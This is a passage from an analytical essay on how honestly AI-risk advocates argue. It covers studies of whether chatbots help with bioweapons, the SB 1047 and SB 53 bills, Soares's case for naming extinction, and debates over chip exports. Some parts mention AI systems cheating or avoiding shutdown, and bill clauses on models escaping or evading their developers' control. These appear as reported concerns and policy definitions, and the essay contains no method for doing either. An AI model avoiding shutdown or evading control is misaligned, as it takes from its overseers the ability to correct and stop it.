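An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind both experiments, defended the field on different grounds. They agreed that none of the papers showed an increase in risk from current models, but said that specialists often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish, such as realistic ways for a non-expert to recreate a past pandemic virus. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws passed on the basis of secret evidence must be beyond reproach in everything they can show, and should pay trusted critics to test their reasoning. The employee replied that democracies already pass laws on nuclear secrets and spying because of what intelligence agencies know.

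Secrecy is a fair reason to withhold a method, but it does not explain the missing control group. Researchers can report how two groups scored without publishing the questions, as OpenAI did two months later. An advocate who relies on confidential evidence can say so, which is more honest than citing a public paper that doesn't support her claim.

1a3orn's most serious accusation was about money. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn offered two possible explanations. In the first, the funder sincerely wanted to know the answer, the researchers left out the control group by mistake, and policy writers then overstated the results. In the second, the funder wanted open models banned and paid for science good enough to cite in a footnote. 1a3orn thought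 the truth might be somewhere between the two.

A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the critique, thought this accusation mattered more than the biology, since either explanation reflected badly on the funder. The commenter was not sure the accusation was true. Someone who had worked for a year and a half at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall the funder requesting only one project, a set of case studies on standards. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had written a paper arguing that developing a bioweapon is far harder than learning how to. 1a3orn had cited that paper against the policy writers. These replies are evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy planned to buy one answer. They are weaker evidence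 against a milder suspicion, shared by some journalists, that researchers learn which conclusions their funders like without being told.

The comments also show how far the impression had spread. The co-founder of a company that uses AI to design drugs had treated biosecurity as "probably the single most important consideration" in deciding whether to support a ban on open models. Another reader admitted taking some of the headline results at face value, and suspected that many people in AI alignment had done the same because biology was outside their field.

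### Three faults that are easy to confuse

The dispute mixes up three accusations, each of which needs different proof.

An advocate *overstates the evidence* when she claims more evidence for a danger than she has. This doesn't depend on which danger she fears most, since even a virologist who fears pandemics above everything else can do it. 1a3orn found fairly good evidence of such overstatement. For example, Seger and colleagues wrote that tests of Anthropic's Claude 2 had found significant potential for biosecurity risk, although Anthropic had said the present effect was probably small. A commenter who thought 1a3orn was exaggerating still found Seger and colleagues' sentence a bit misleading.

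An advocate can also stress a danger she ranks second, and better evidence would not fix this. Even if a flawless trial proved that chatbots help terrorists, a legislator would still not know that the advocate fears loss of control more. Soares objects to this omission in briefings that stop at bioweapons. 1a3orn's citation check could not detect this fault because it did not show what anyone privately feared.

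The remaining fault is *choosing a danger because it supports a policy the speaker wants for other reasons*. She might want to stop open releases because nobody could withdraw a model that proved uncontrollable, but talk about terrorists because legislators already fear them. A company that wanted fewer free competitors could use the same argument without fearing either danger. A speaker who ranks bioweapons first can still commit this fault if she settled on the policy before she looked at the biology.

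One way to tell whether an advocate fears misalignment more than the bioweapons she cites is to ask what besides a ban would satisfy her. Commenters under 1a3orn's post suggested several narrower remedies. Developers could remove professional-level material on dangerous biology from the training data before releasing a model. Regulators could restrict the specialised AI tools that design new biological agents, but not general chatbots. Gopal and colleagues had proposed making developers liable for catastrophes and requiring them to buy insurance, though 1a3orn thought this would amount to a ban in practice. An advocate who mainly fears terrorists should welcome any narrow remedy that works, but one who mainly fears loss of control will still oppose the release. A legislator who has just required the data filter may then reasonably ask why she told him the problem was bioweapons.

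An advocate's ranking of AI risks can also depend on the bill. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that open models pose only a limited threat of takeover, because they trail the best closed models by about six months and the world would have some warning. The essay expresses more concern about people misusing them. An advocate who agreed could rank loss of control first for AI in general and bioweapons first for open models, and she would be right to lead with bioweapons in a hearing on open models. People who take the danger seriously may still start out favouring open source. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* starts from a strong presumption in its favour, but still holds that nobody should dismiss the worry about terrorists.

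### Specialists who put this danger first

Some people lead with bioweapons because they fear them most. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who worked on both of the experiments that lacked control groups, published *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a paper about deliberately caused pandemics, in 2022, before chatbots became a political issue. Despite the weaknesses of those experiments, it would be odd to suspect him of talking about pandemics to hide a fear of misaligned AI.

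Specialists like him can argue for this concern without showing that AI has a large effect. 1a3orn had noted that the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and suggested that a hundred such attacks might be worth accepting in exchange for cures for several cancers. A commenter objected that past attacks are a poor guide, because people in biosecurity think the worst cases could kill billions or end civilisation. The commenter was not sure whether to believe them, since the public case was thin. But if they are right, even a small contribution from AI would matter. If an attack that kills 100 million people had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, it would cause an average of 100,000 deaths a year. If AI raised that chance to 0.14%, it would add 40,000 deaths a year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone could sincerely put this danger first while admitting that the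 evidence about AI is weak.

She would then have to argue that the effect may be small but the stakes are enormous. A legislator might respond differently to that argument than to "studies show that chatbots help people make bioweapons". He might, for instance, decide to spend the money on detecting outbreaks, which would help against pandemics from any source.

### What the controlled studies found

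The first studies with the missing comparison appeared in January 2024. For the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 teams play attackers and spend up to seven weeks writing plans. Eleven teams had the internet and one of two chatbots, and four had only the internet. Experts in biology and security scored each plan for feasibility on a nine-point scale, and the teams with chatbots did not score significantly better.

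In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. With GPT-4, the biologists scored an average of 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI found that participants could find dangerous material online more easily than it had expected, which supports 1a3orn's point about search engines.

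The two groups of researchers drew different conclusions from similar results. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023, while OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 might help experts find information. Neither study was large enough to settle the matter. Mouton and colleagues had only four teams without a chatbot and thought that differences between the teams probably mattered far more than the chatbots did. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of 100 people was enough to detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned against treating either result as conclusive. Failing to find an effect in a small study is weak evidence that there is none, so a sceptic who cited the RAND study as proof of safety would also be overstating the evidence.

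At least one person thought it important to publicise the negative result because they believed they had passed on the earlier warnings in a monthly newsletter and in private conversations. They posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of*.

In 2025, the developers began taking precautions without waiting for proof that they were needed. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons. It said it had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule this out. In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT Agent and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. An advocate who later told a legislator that "even the companies admit their models can help make bioweapons"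 would be misrepresenting these precautions as evidence that the models have that ability.

Specialists still disagreed. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models could already guide a motivated user. RAND published this paper too, almost a year and a half after its negative result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, one of whom complained that the research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The federation advised policymakers to avoid overconfidence in either direction, since impressive answers may not lead to success in a laboratory and today's obstacles may not last. The Future of Life Institute, better known for its 2023 call to pause the training of the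 most powerful AI systems, supported the meeting and contributed a background paper.

Written plans reveal little about whether a person could carry them out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot that tested novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work alone on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. All had the internet, and half also had the leading chatbots of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not significant.

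Both the researchers and outside experts had expected more people to succeed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with chatbots and 18.8% without, and a panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Some results still hinted at a benefit. People with chatbots got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and an analysis devised after the trial estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

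The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. Each had a representative on the advisory board, which approved publication. 1a3orn had complained that funders in this field paid for research that could only find danger. But this trial could have found that chatbots made little difference to novices, and its main result suggested this.

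Computer-based tests are less reassuring. In Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift*, non-experts with AI consistently beat a group limited to internet search, and on several tests they also beat trained experts. In its 2026 system card describing Claude Mythos Preview's tests and risks, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. Even their best plans were not fully viable. Anthropic was testing its own product, but unlike in 2023 it gave scores and a comparison with internet search.

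These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a novice who can answer questions about a procedure may still fail to carry it out. How much they should worry a legislator depends on whom he is worried about. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on which people AI helps most. Evidence has grown that AI helps trained biologists make better plans, but there is still no experimental support for the scenario many people imagined in 2023, in which an untrained terrorist follows a chatbot's instructions in a lab. Hong and colleagues warned that their trial should not be treated as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

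### Whether an early warning was honest

Whether the warnings of 2023 were honest depends on what the speakers knew and how confident they claimed to be, not on how well the warnings have held up. Suppose an engineer says that tests have shown a bridge to be unsafe, when nobody has tested it. If the bridge later collapses, she was right about the bridge, but she still made a false claim about the tests. If she had said only that she expected the bridge to fail, the collapse would be some evidence of good judgement.

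By this standard Amodei's testimony holds up fairly well. He separated what current systems could do from what he expected, gave a timeframe of two to three years, and said the risk depended on safeguards. That period ended in mid-2026, and no published trial has shown AI filling in *all* the missing steps for a novice. His forecast may prove to have been too early, but that would not make it dishonest. The weakness, as 1a3orn pointed out, was that senators had to take his account of Anthropic's private tests on trust.

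Gopal and colleagues claimed that future models would help non-experts more than a search engine does. Evidence from Scale Labs has since supported this claim, at least for work done on a computer. But Gopal and colleagues' own experiment did not show it, and readers who thought in 2023 that it had were mistaken, regardless of later evidence. Similarly, 1a3orn's statement that the cited papers lacked a proper comparison would remain true even if a terrorist later used a chatbot for help with a bioweapon.

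An advocate in 2023 could have said, "I expect future models to help terrorists, but nobody has yet published a controlled comparison between a chatbot and a search engine." A legislator could still have acted on that, since governments often guard against dangers that nobody has measured. If the caveat would have made him lose interest, then his interest depended on believing that such evidence existed, and he was entitled to know that it didn't.

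## California's SB 1047 and the argument for naming extinction

A bill's text is public, whereas private briefings leave few records. In 2024, people who feared that AI could end humanity helped draft California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against disaster. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Soares, a friend of some of the drafters, had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction.

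### What the bill contained

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which the bill defined in four ways:

1. Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them.
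3. Harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.
4. Other grave harms of comparable severity.

The clause on limited oversight comes closest to describing loss of control. It would cover a model that crippled a power grid to stop its operators from switching it off, but also an obedient model that a reckless owner left running unattended. The definitions don't mention extinction, but it would count as mass casualties.

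The bill's duties fit a fear of loss of control rather better. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to shut down the model and every copy the developer controlled, and to describe when it would do so. The developer also had to consider whether someone could use the model to create another dangerous one. The bill barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required a yearly outside audit from 2026. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. These incidents included a model acting without a user's request and the "escape" of a model's weights, which the bill listed separately from theft.

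The drafters also addressed 1a3orn's objection about bioweapons research. The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares wrote that the bill "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports". This understates the bill, which banned some releases and required a means of shutdown. But he rightly added in the comments that the bill made at most "the faintest of allusions" to extinction. Neither the definitions nor the findings, where legislators explain why they are acting, mention extinction or superintelligence. The findings do warn about AI that is "not properly subject to human controls", but the examples that follow are weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons. A reader could easily take "human controls" to mean regulation.

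An earlier draft of SB 1047 focused more on misuse. It defined a hazardous capability as a model's capability "to be used to enable" certain harms, according to a commenter who quoted it under *On the Proposed California SB 1047*. The final version covered harms that a model caused or enabled.

Committee staff described the danger to legislators more bluntly than the bill's drafters did. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the danger as "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction" and called the amended version a strong framework for overseeing it. The same words appear in an open letter that current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024.

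The bill is also hard to read as one person's account of what they feared. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as co-sponsors. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047* (2024), written from the supporters' side, describes Economic Security California Action as an ordinary progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster and had its wish list merged into the bill. Soares allowed that the text might reflect what its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, wanted. A legislator has less reason to infer anyone's private ranking of harms from a list in a bill than from a list an advocate gives in person.

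Some outsiders got a muddled impression of what the supporters feared. Fortune (2024) said supporters thought unchecked AI could pose "existential threats", and gave as examples attacks on critical infrastructure and the creation of nuclear weapons. This is only one article, but its readers would not have learned from it that some supporters were worried about the AI itself.

### Why Soares wanted the bill to name extinction

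One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, thought the veto proved him wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who had said that regulation would set the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who had said it would entrench the big technology companies. He took these remarks as evidence that politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry for the benefit of its largest firms. He considered this a natural mistake, because people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. He admitted that the veto fitted both his view and his friend's.

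The quotations are weak evidence about the bill, because both, as Soares gives them, are about regulation in general, and neither man had a vote in California. A politician can also worry about China while taking the danger seriously. Soares reports that Vance, after reading a scenario about superintelligence, was asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

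A critic in the comments objected that the story of the dinner with an elected official did not show that speakers need courage, and Soares replied with a numbered list of the essay's claims. He claimed that people often care about one danger and talk about another because it seems more palatable. He also suspected that many of them mistake their own discomfort at saying something radical for evidence that it would go badly. In between, he called the practice a grave mistake and gave six reasons:

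| Soares's reason | Evidence he cited for it |
|---|---|
| Listeners are often willing to discuss the speaker's real concern | The dinner with an elected official |
| Raising the real concern as if it were shameful is a poor test of how people respond to it | None in particular |
| Time spent on other dangers is lost to the main one | The dinner |
| Other dangers confuse people who are trying to understand the situation | Remarks by Cruz, Vance and others |
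| They turn possible allies into opponents | The same remarks |
| They make listeners suspicious | The same remarks |

Only the reason about confusion concerns what the listener ends up believing. The others are mostly about whether the tactic works, and an advocate who rejected them all would still owe her listener the truth. Soares knows that people suspect him of dodging "a taboo tradeoff between honesty and effectiveness". If he is right about what works, advocates lose little effectiveness by being honest.

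The argument relies heavily on the dinner at which an official turned out to be more worried about superintelligence than the guests had dared to sound. Soares added that it took place in late 2024, that the other guests told him afterwards how surprised they were, and that they have since spoken more frankly in meetings, apparently with good results. The story shows that advocates can underestimate an official's concern, but not how often they do, because Soares was collecting stories of this kind and a guest whose frankness had gone badly would have told a different one.

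Soares's standard for candour is less demanding than the word "courage" suggests. The sentence about terrorists and bioweapons is cowardly only if the speaker thinks superintelligence is a pressing danger. It is also cowardly for a speaker who thinks the chance of a disaster is large to say that it deserves attention even if the listener considers it very unlikely. The statement isn't false, but it invites the listener to suppose that the speaker agrees with him about the odds. Soares called it courageous for someone to say that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, and that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next person. He did call the act of building it perhaps a bit cowardly.

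A speaker can meet this standard in one sentence and then talk about something else. Soares suggests telling a senator that he needn't agree, stating one's best understanding of the evidence, and offering to work together wherever interests overlap. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in the weekly newsletter *AI #123* (2025) that he often stresses smaller dangers himself and sees nothing wrong with it as long as the speaker doesn't hide the main objection. In those cases he would say that he worries about superintelligence, but that AI will cause the smaller harm even if superintelligence never comes. This cancels the false implicature that Grice's account predicts and leaves the security argument intact.

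### What people would say if everyone already agreed

Soares bet that people would stop leading with bioweapons if everyone already thought the race to superintelligence was suicidal. Only the audience's beliefs change in this hypothetical, so a speaker who would then open with a different danger must have chosen her present opening to suit the audience. Soares also guessed that SB 1047 would have read very differently if its drafters had believed that everyone knew how reckless the race was.

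The test can wrongly pass some people and wrongly fail others. If everyone feared superintelligence, governments would presumably be working hard on it, and an advocate who ranked it first might focus on bioweapons because fewer people were dealing with them. She would pass, even though she is hiding her ranking today. A biologist who ranks bioweapons first might fail, because every meeting would start with superintelligence.

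Even an accurate result would show only that she adapts her argument to her audience, as teachers and lawyers do, not that she has misled anyone.

One could approximate the test by comparing what an advocate tells colleagues who share her fear with what she tells officials. If she talks about loss of control at a safety conference and only about pathogens in a Senate office the next day, the audience is the most likely reason for the change. She might still have a good explanation, such as a hearing on DNA screening, and could give it if asked.

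### The book endorsements

Soares's main evidence that frankness works came from seeking endorsements before publishing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of his institute. Soares thinks they approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. He had expected much less from people in that field. Most of the people they could reach through a distant acquaintance, such as a childhood friend of someone's son, also endorsed the book. Among these he names the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry.

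He was open about how these results had been filtered. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. He and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of everyone they approached, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so there is no overall success rate.

Praise from five out of seven people would be limited evidence even without the filtering. If the seven had been a random sample of national security professionals, the share who would praise the book could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. They weren't, and people who agree to read a book with that title may already be unusually open to it. A commenter involved with the book replied that the endorsements would be surprising even if cherry-picked, because such endorsements are usually impossible to find. That is a fair answer to anyone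 who thinks no serious security professional would praise such a blunt book, but it doesn't help an advocate estimate how the next official will react.

The endorsements also lack a comparison, as did the bioweapons studies of 2023. Nobody sent similar readers a book that warned of nothing worse than bioweapons and counted how many endorsed it. Soares may have shown that more people accept blunt warnings than his friends thought, but he hasn't shown that blunt warnings work better than milder ones.

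Politicians gave the least encouraging response. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but when the essay was written, none would endorse it publicly. Legislators have to vote in public, so an advocate who wanted to pass SB 1047 could reasonably have worried about this gap. That worry would be a reason to be careful about what she asked a legislator to say publicly, but not to hide her main fear from him in private.

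The friend who had helped draft the bill said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their sense of what people would accept. But the friend still wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, since frankness that worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

### Whether a bolder bill would have passed

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued with Soares at length in the comments. He thought a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and that fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He couldn't think of anyone who opposed the bill but would have supported a stronger one. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it certainly wouldn't have, and he thought they had probably persuaded Newsom to veto it.

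Soares answered that he had wanted a bill that explicitly addressed a looming danger described by scientists and industry leaders, with provisions to match, rather than the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that this would make the bill *less* likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he warned that this memory could be hindsight. If the memory is correct, he and Shlegeris largely agreed about the bill's chances but disagreed about its purpose. Shlegeris thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, while Soares thought its effect on the conversation was somewhere between neutral and quite bad, because it implied that annual safety reports could deal with the problem.

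Newsom's reasons for the veto don't help Soares much. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on evidence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the point about small models disingenuous, but a commenter on his *Sad times for AI safety* (2024) thought the demand for "empirical evidence and science" was Newsom's best reason. A governor who wants evidence will find less of it for extinction than for cyberattacks. The Assembly committee later answered similar critics by quoting the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warns that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. The committee could make the same argument about extinction, but a politician who accepted it would have to act before there was proof.

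Mowshowitz doubted that tougher legal requirements would have helped SB 1047, but he thought franker messaging, including in the bill's text, would have improved its chances. In his view, opponents noticed the fear of extinction anyway and attacked the bill for it, while most of the public debate was about smaller harms, so people never learned the reasoning behind the bill. If he is right, leaving out extinction did little to protect the drafters.

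Another commenter on the essay thought it hardly mattered whether the bill was about extinction, because sensible politicians care about what a law will do and know that its effects can differ from what its supporters claim. This is a good reason not to demand a full account of motives in every bill, but it is less convincing when the effects depend on what happens next. SB 1047 would have set up a board to approve future changes to the definition of a covered model, and a legislator might want to know whether the bill's supporters would be satisfied with it or were planning to ask for a halt.

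Shlegeris also doubted that frank advocates deserved the credit for changing opinion in Washington. He thought people there had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares agreed that growing capabilities mattered, but said that congressional staff had already been receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. He thought examples of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown had mattered just as much, and he gave some credit to the people who had spent two years showing such examples to members of Congress. Neither man had a way to separate these causes. If Shlegeris is right, the endorsements of 2025 are weak evidence of how legislators would have received a blunter bill a year earlier.

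A former PauseAI worker offered evidence from recruiting the public. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, and the worker had expected people who joined for other reasons to become concerned about extinction, just as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, nobody responded. Press campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The worker now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything the group does. This supports Soares's claim that the palatable concern is sometimes not the more persuasive one, but the artists' lack of response is weak evidence of how a senator would respond to a briefing on pathogens.

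### When the blunt version would be dishonest

Some people thought it would be dishonest to talk as Soares wanted. He thought that advocates who argue about whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90% seem merely unsure to officials, when they could say together that "this is ridiculous and should stop". A commenter on the essay who held something like the 25% view replied that they couldn't honestly say this. They could imagine many ways in which a movement to stop AI would make things much worse, so they would have to specify what they wanted it to do. They compared this message to that of leftists in Iran who declared that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should stop. The leftists were right in a sense, but what followed depended enormously on how the regime ended.

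The next commenter thought that people with such doubts often mislead outsiders in the other direction. These people privately wish AI development would stop and think the present situation is crazy, but worry that a badly designed halt would do harm. Officials instead hear that stopping is naive and that continuing with some safeguards is best. The first commenter admitted sometimes making this mistake and was now trying to say "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this" more consistently.

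As this exchange shows, an advocate can tell an official that AI might kill everyone without endorsing a halt that she doesn't trust. If she borrows a slogan bolder than her beliefs, he will misjudge them again, this time because she overstated them. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made a related point in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted. He does not believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but he thinks people can say without embarrassment that there is a real threat to humanity's existence and that society should do more about it. He wasn't convinced that people should always share their concerns, and his advice was about how to share them once they had decided to.

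Shlegeris also worried about tone. He thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener might find it strange, because the listener then feels foolish and stops raising objections. He tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe, and said he wasn't asking anyone to pretend to find something obvious.

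### The charge that the bill's sponsors hid their views

Soares thought the drafters' caution had weakened their case. Some opponents of the bill considered that caution deceptive and charged that the talking points about weapons and infrastructure hid how likely Dan Hendrycks thought doom was. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill.

But Hendrycks had made his fear public well before the bill existed. In May 2023 his centre published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI whom Fortune later listed among the bill's supporters. The same year, Hendrycks published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, in which he argued that competition could produce selfish AI systems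 and that people could lose control of the future to them.

The charge is stronger if it concerns how *likely* Hendrycks thought disaster was. Lists circulating online put his estimate above 80%, but the statement gave no probability. A legislator who had read it would have known that Hendrycks feared extinction, but might have supposed he thought it a remote possibility, like nuclear war. Soares would call that understatement, which is a different fault from hiding the danger altogether. The statement's many signatories disagreed about the odds and could not have agreed on a number.

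A public record also helps only those who look at it. A legislator who met one of the sponsors and heard only about weapons could have left with the wrong idea of the sponsor's concerns. Hendrycks's publications make it likely that he would have answered a direct question truthfully, but they don't show what the bill's supporters told legislators who never asked.

### How SB 53 described loss of control

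Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill listed three ways a model might create a "catastrophic risk". It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could end up "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

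Nothing in SB 1047 was as direct as this last clause, which does not require a terrorist, a hostile state or even a crime. The clause still stops well short of extinction. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* (2025) put the bill's threshold at 50 or more people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and reported that only companies making at least $500 million a year would have to comply.

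Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, which described loss of control more plainly. This makes it hard to argue that mentioning the subject at all would have doomed SB 1047, and it fits Mowshowitz's view that supporters could have been franker without making the bill tougher. But the drafter who had wanted a weaker bill could also cite SB 53 as support, because it relied mainly on disclosure and dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Newsom also had a new reason to sign. CalMatters noted that a report he commissioned after the veto had recommended protecting whistleblowers and more openness about how companies develop their models.

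## Chip export controls: arguing from premises one rejects

In debates about AI chip exports, some advocates argue from the premise that the United States should build superintelligence before China does, even though they think pursuing that goal could kill everyone. People who warn officials about bioweapons, by contrast, usually do believe that bioweapons are dangerous, even if they fear misalignment more.

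Training advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. The US government restricts their sale to China. The Biden administration added a "diffusion rule", which sorted other countries into tiers and limited sales to the less trusted ones, partly to keep chips from reaching China through them. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped this rule and backed chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #55* (2025) reported. Officials promised a replacement but gave no date, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Older controls on exports to more than 40 countries stayed in force.

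### The dispute over Mowshowitz's argument

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, defended the change by saying that the country that spreads its technology fastest will win. He complained that almost 200 pages of regulation were keeping even close partners from adopting American technology. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) accepted Sacks's premise of a race and replied that, if the race is to superintelligence, it matters who has the chips, not who earns money by selling them. Mowshowitz thought that chips sold to Malaysia were ending up in China, and that chips sold to the Gulf states might end up there too. He argued that strict controls would cost Nvidia little because it could sell every chip it made to friendlier buyers anyway. He conceded that the old rule had put some reliable allies in the wrong tier and that a simpler one might work.

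He opened by complaining that the government was determined "to lose the AI race in the name of winning the AI race". He added that anyone who put winning first should at least try to win.

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, found these claims bizarre. In the comments he called them an example of "jumping down the slippery slope", a mistake he considered surprisingly common among people in AI safety. He said they look at a situation abstractly, conclude that everyone must slide towards a bad outcome, and then get annoyed at people who aren't sliding, because proving their analysis right feels better than leaving those people alone. Ngo admitted to a similar urge to explain economics to a kind shopkeeper who charges less than the market price. He finished with an old joke about the French Revolution, in which the guillotine jams twice and the executioners release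 two prisoners. The third, an engineer, looks up at the blade and says he can see the problem.

A commenter called orthonormal replied by setting out the argument in three claims:

- **X:** It is good for the United States to build superintelligence fast, before China does.
- **Y:** The United States should have rules that make it harder for China to catch up.
- **Z:** Nobody should be building superintelligence soon.

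On this account, Mowshowitz was writing for people who oppose export controls but accept a premise that he rejects. He thinks his own beliefs about superintelligence also support the controls. By showing his readers that their premise implies support for the controls, he gives them a reason to back them without first changing their minds about superintelligence.

So Mowshowitz isn't contradicting himself, since anyone can say "if X, then Y" while denying X. But the joke still applies, because the engineer would have done better to keep quiet even though what he says about the guillotine is true.

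The defence also covers only part of the post. Mowshowitz criticised the government for failing to clear the way for the nuclear power that American data centres need, and for scaring off talented foreigners. Fixing these problems would help America win, but a person who thinks nobody should build superintelligence soon has no obvious reason to want them fixed, so Ngo's criticism is much harder to answer here. Nuclear power may make little practical difference, though. Another commenter, ErickBall, pointed out that if superintelligence is about eight years away or less, new American reactors will arrive too late to power the data centres that matter.

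Orthonormal also simplified what Mowshowitz believes. Mowshowitz disagrees with people who put winning ahead of human survival, but he also writes that he strongly wants America to lead in the most capable AI, including superintelligence. He seems to think that building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it would be fatal, but that if somebody is going to build it anyway, America should build it first. If so, he was relying less on his opponents' premises than orthonormal suggested.

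### Whether someone who fears superintelligence should want the controls

The argument is worth making only if Z supports Y, which Thane Ruthenis, also in the comments, doubted. Ruthenis thought people who fear superintelligence should be glad when the US government blunders, and should not risk interrupting it. Ruthenis thought it would be bad for OpenAI to give its models away, because that would speed up other countries without slowing America. But a failure to build power plants slows only America, which Ruthenis considered great. Selling chips abroad slows America while speeding up others, and Ruthenis thought even this might be good, because the buyers would use the chips less well or for something other than AGI.

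Ruthenis took one argument for the controls seriously. If the chips stay in Western hands, a US government that later decides to ban AGI research will find it easier to enforce the ban or negotiate one with China. But Ruthenis would still give up that advantage for a few more years before AGI arrives.

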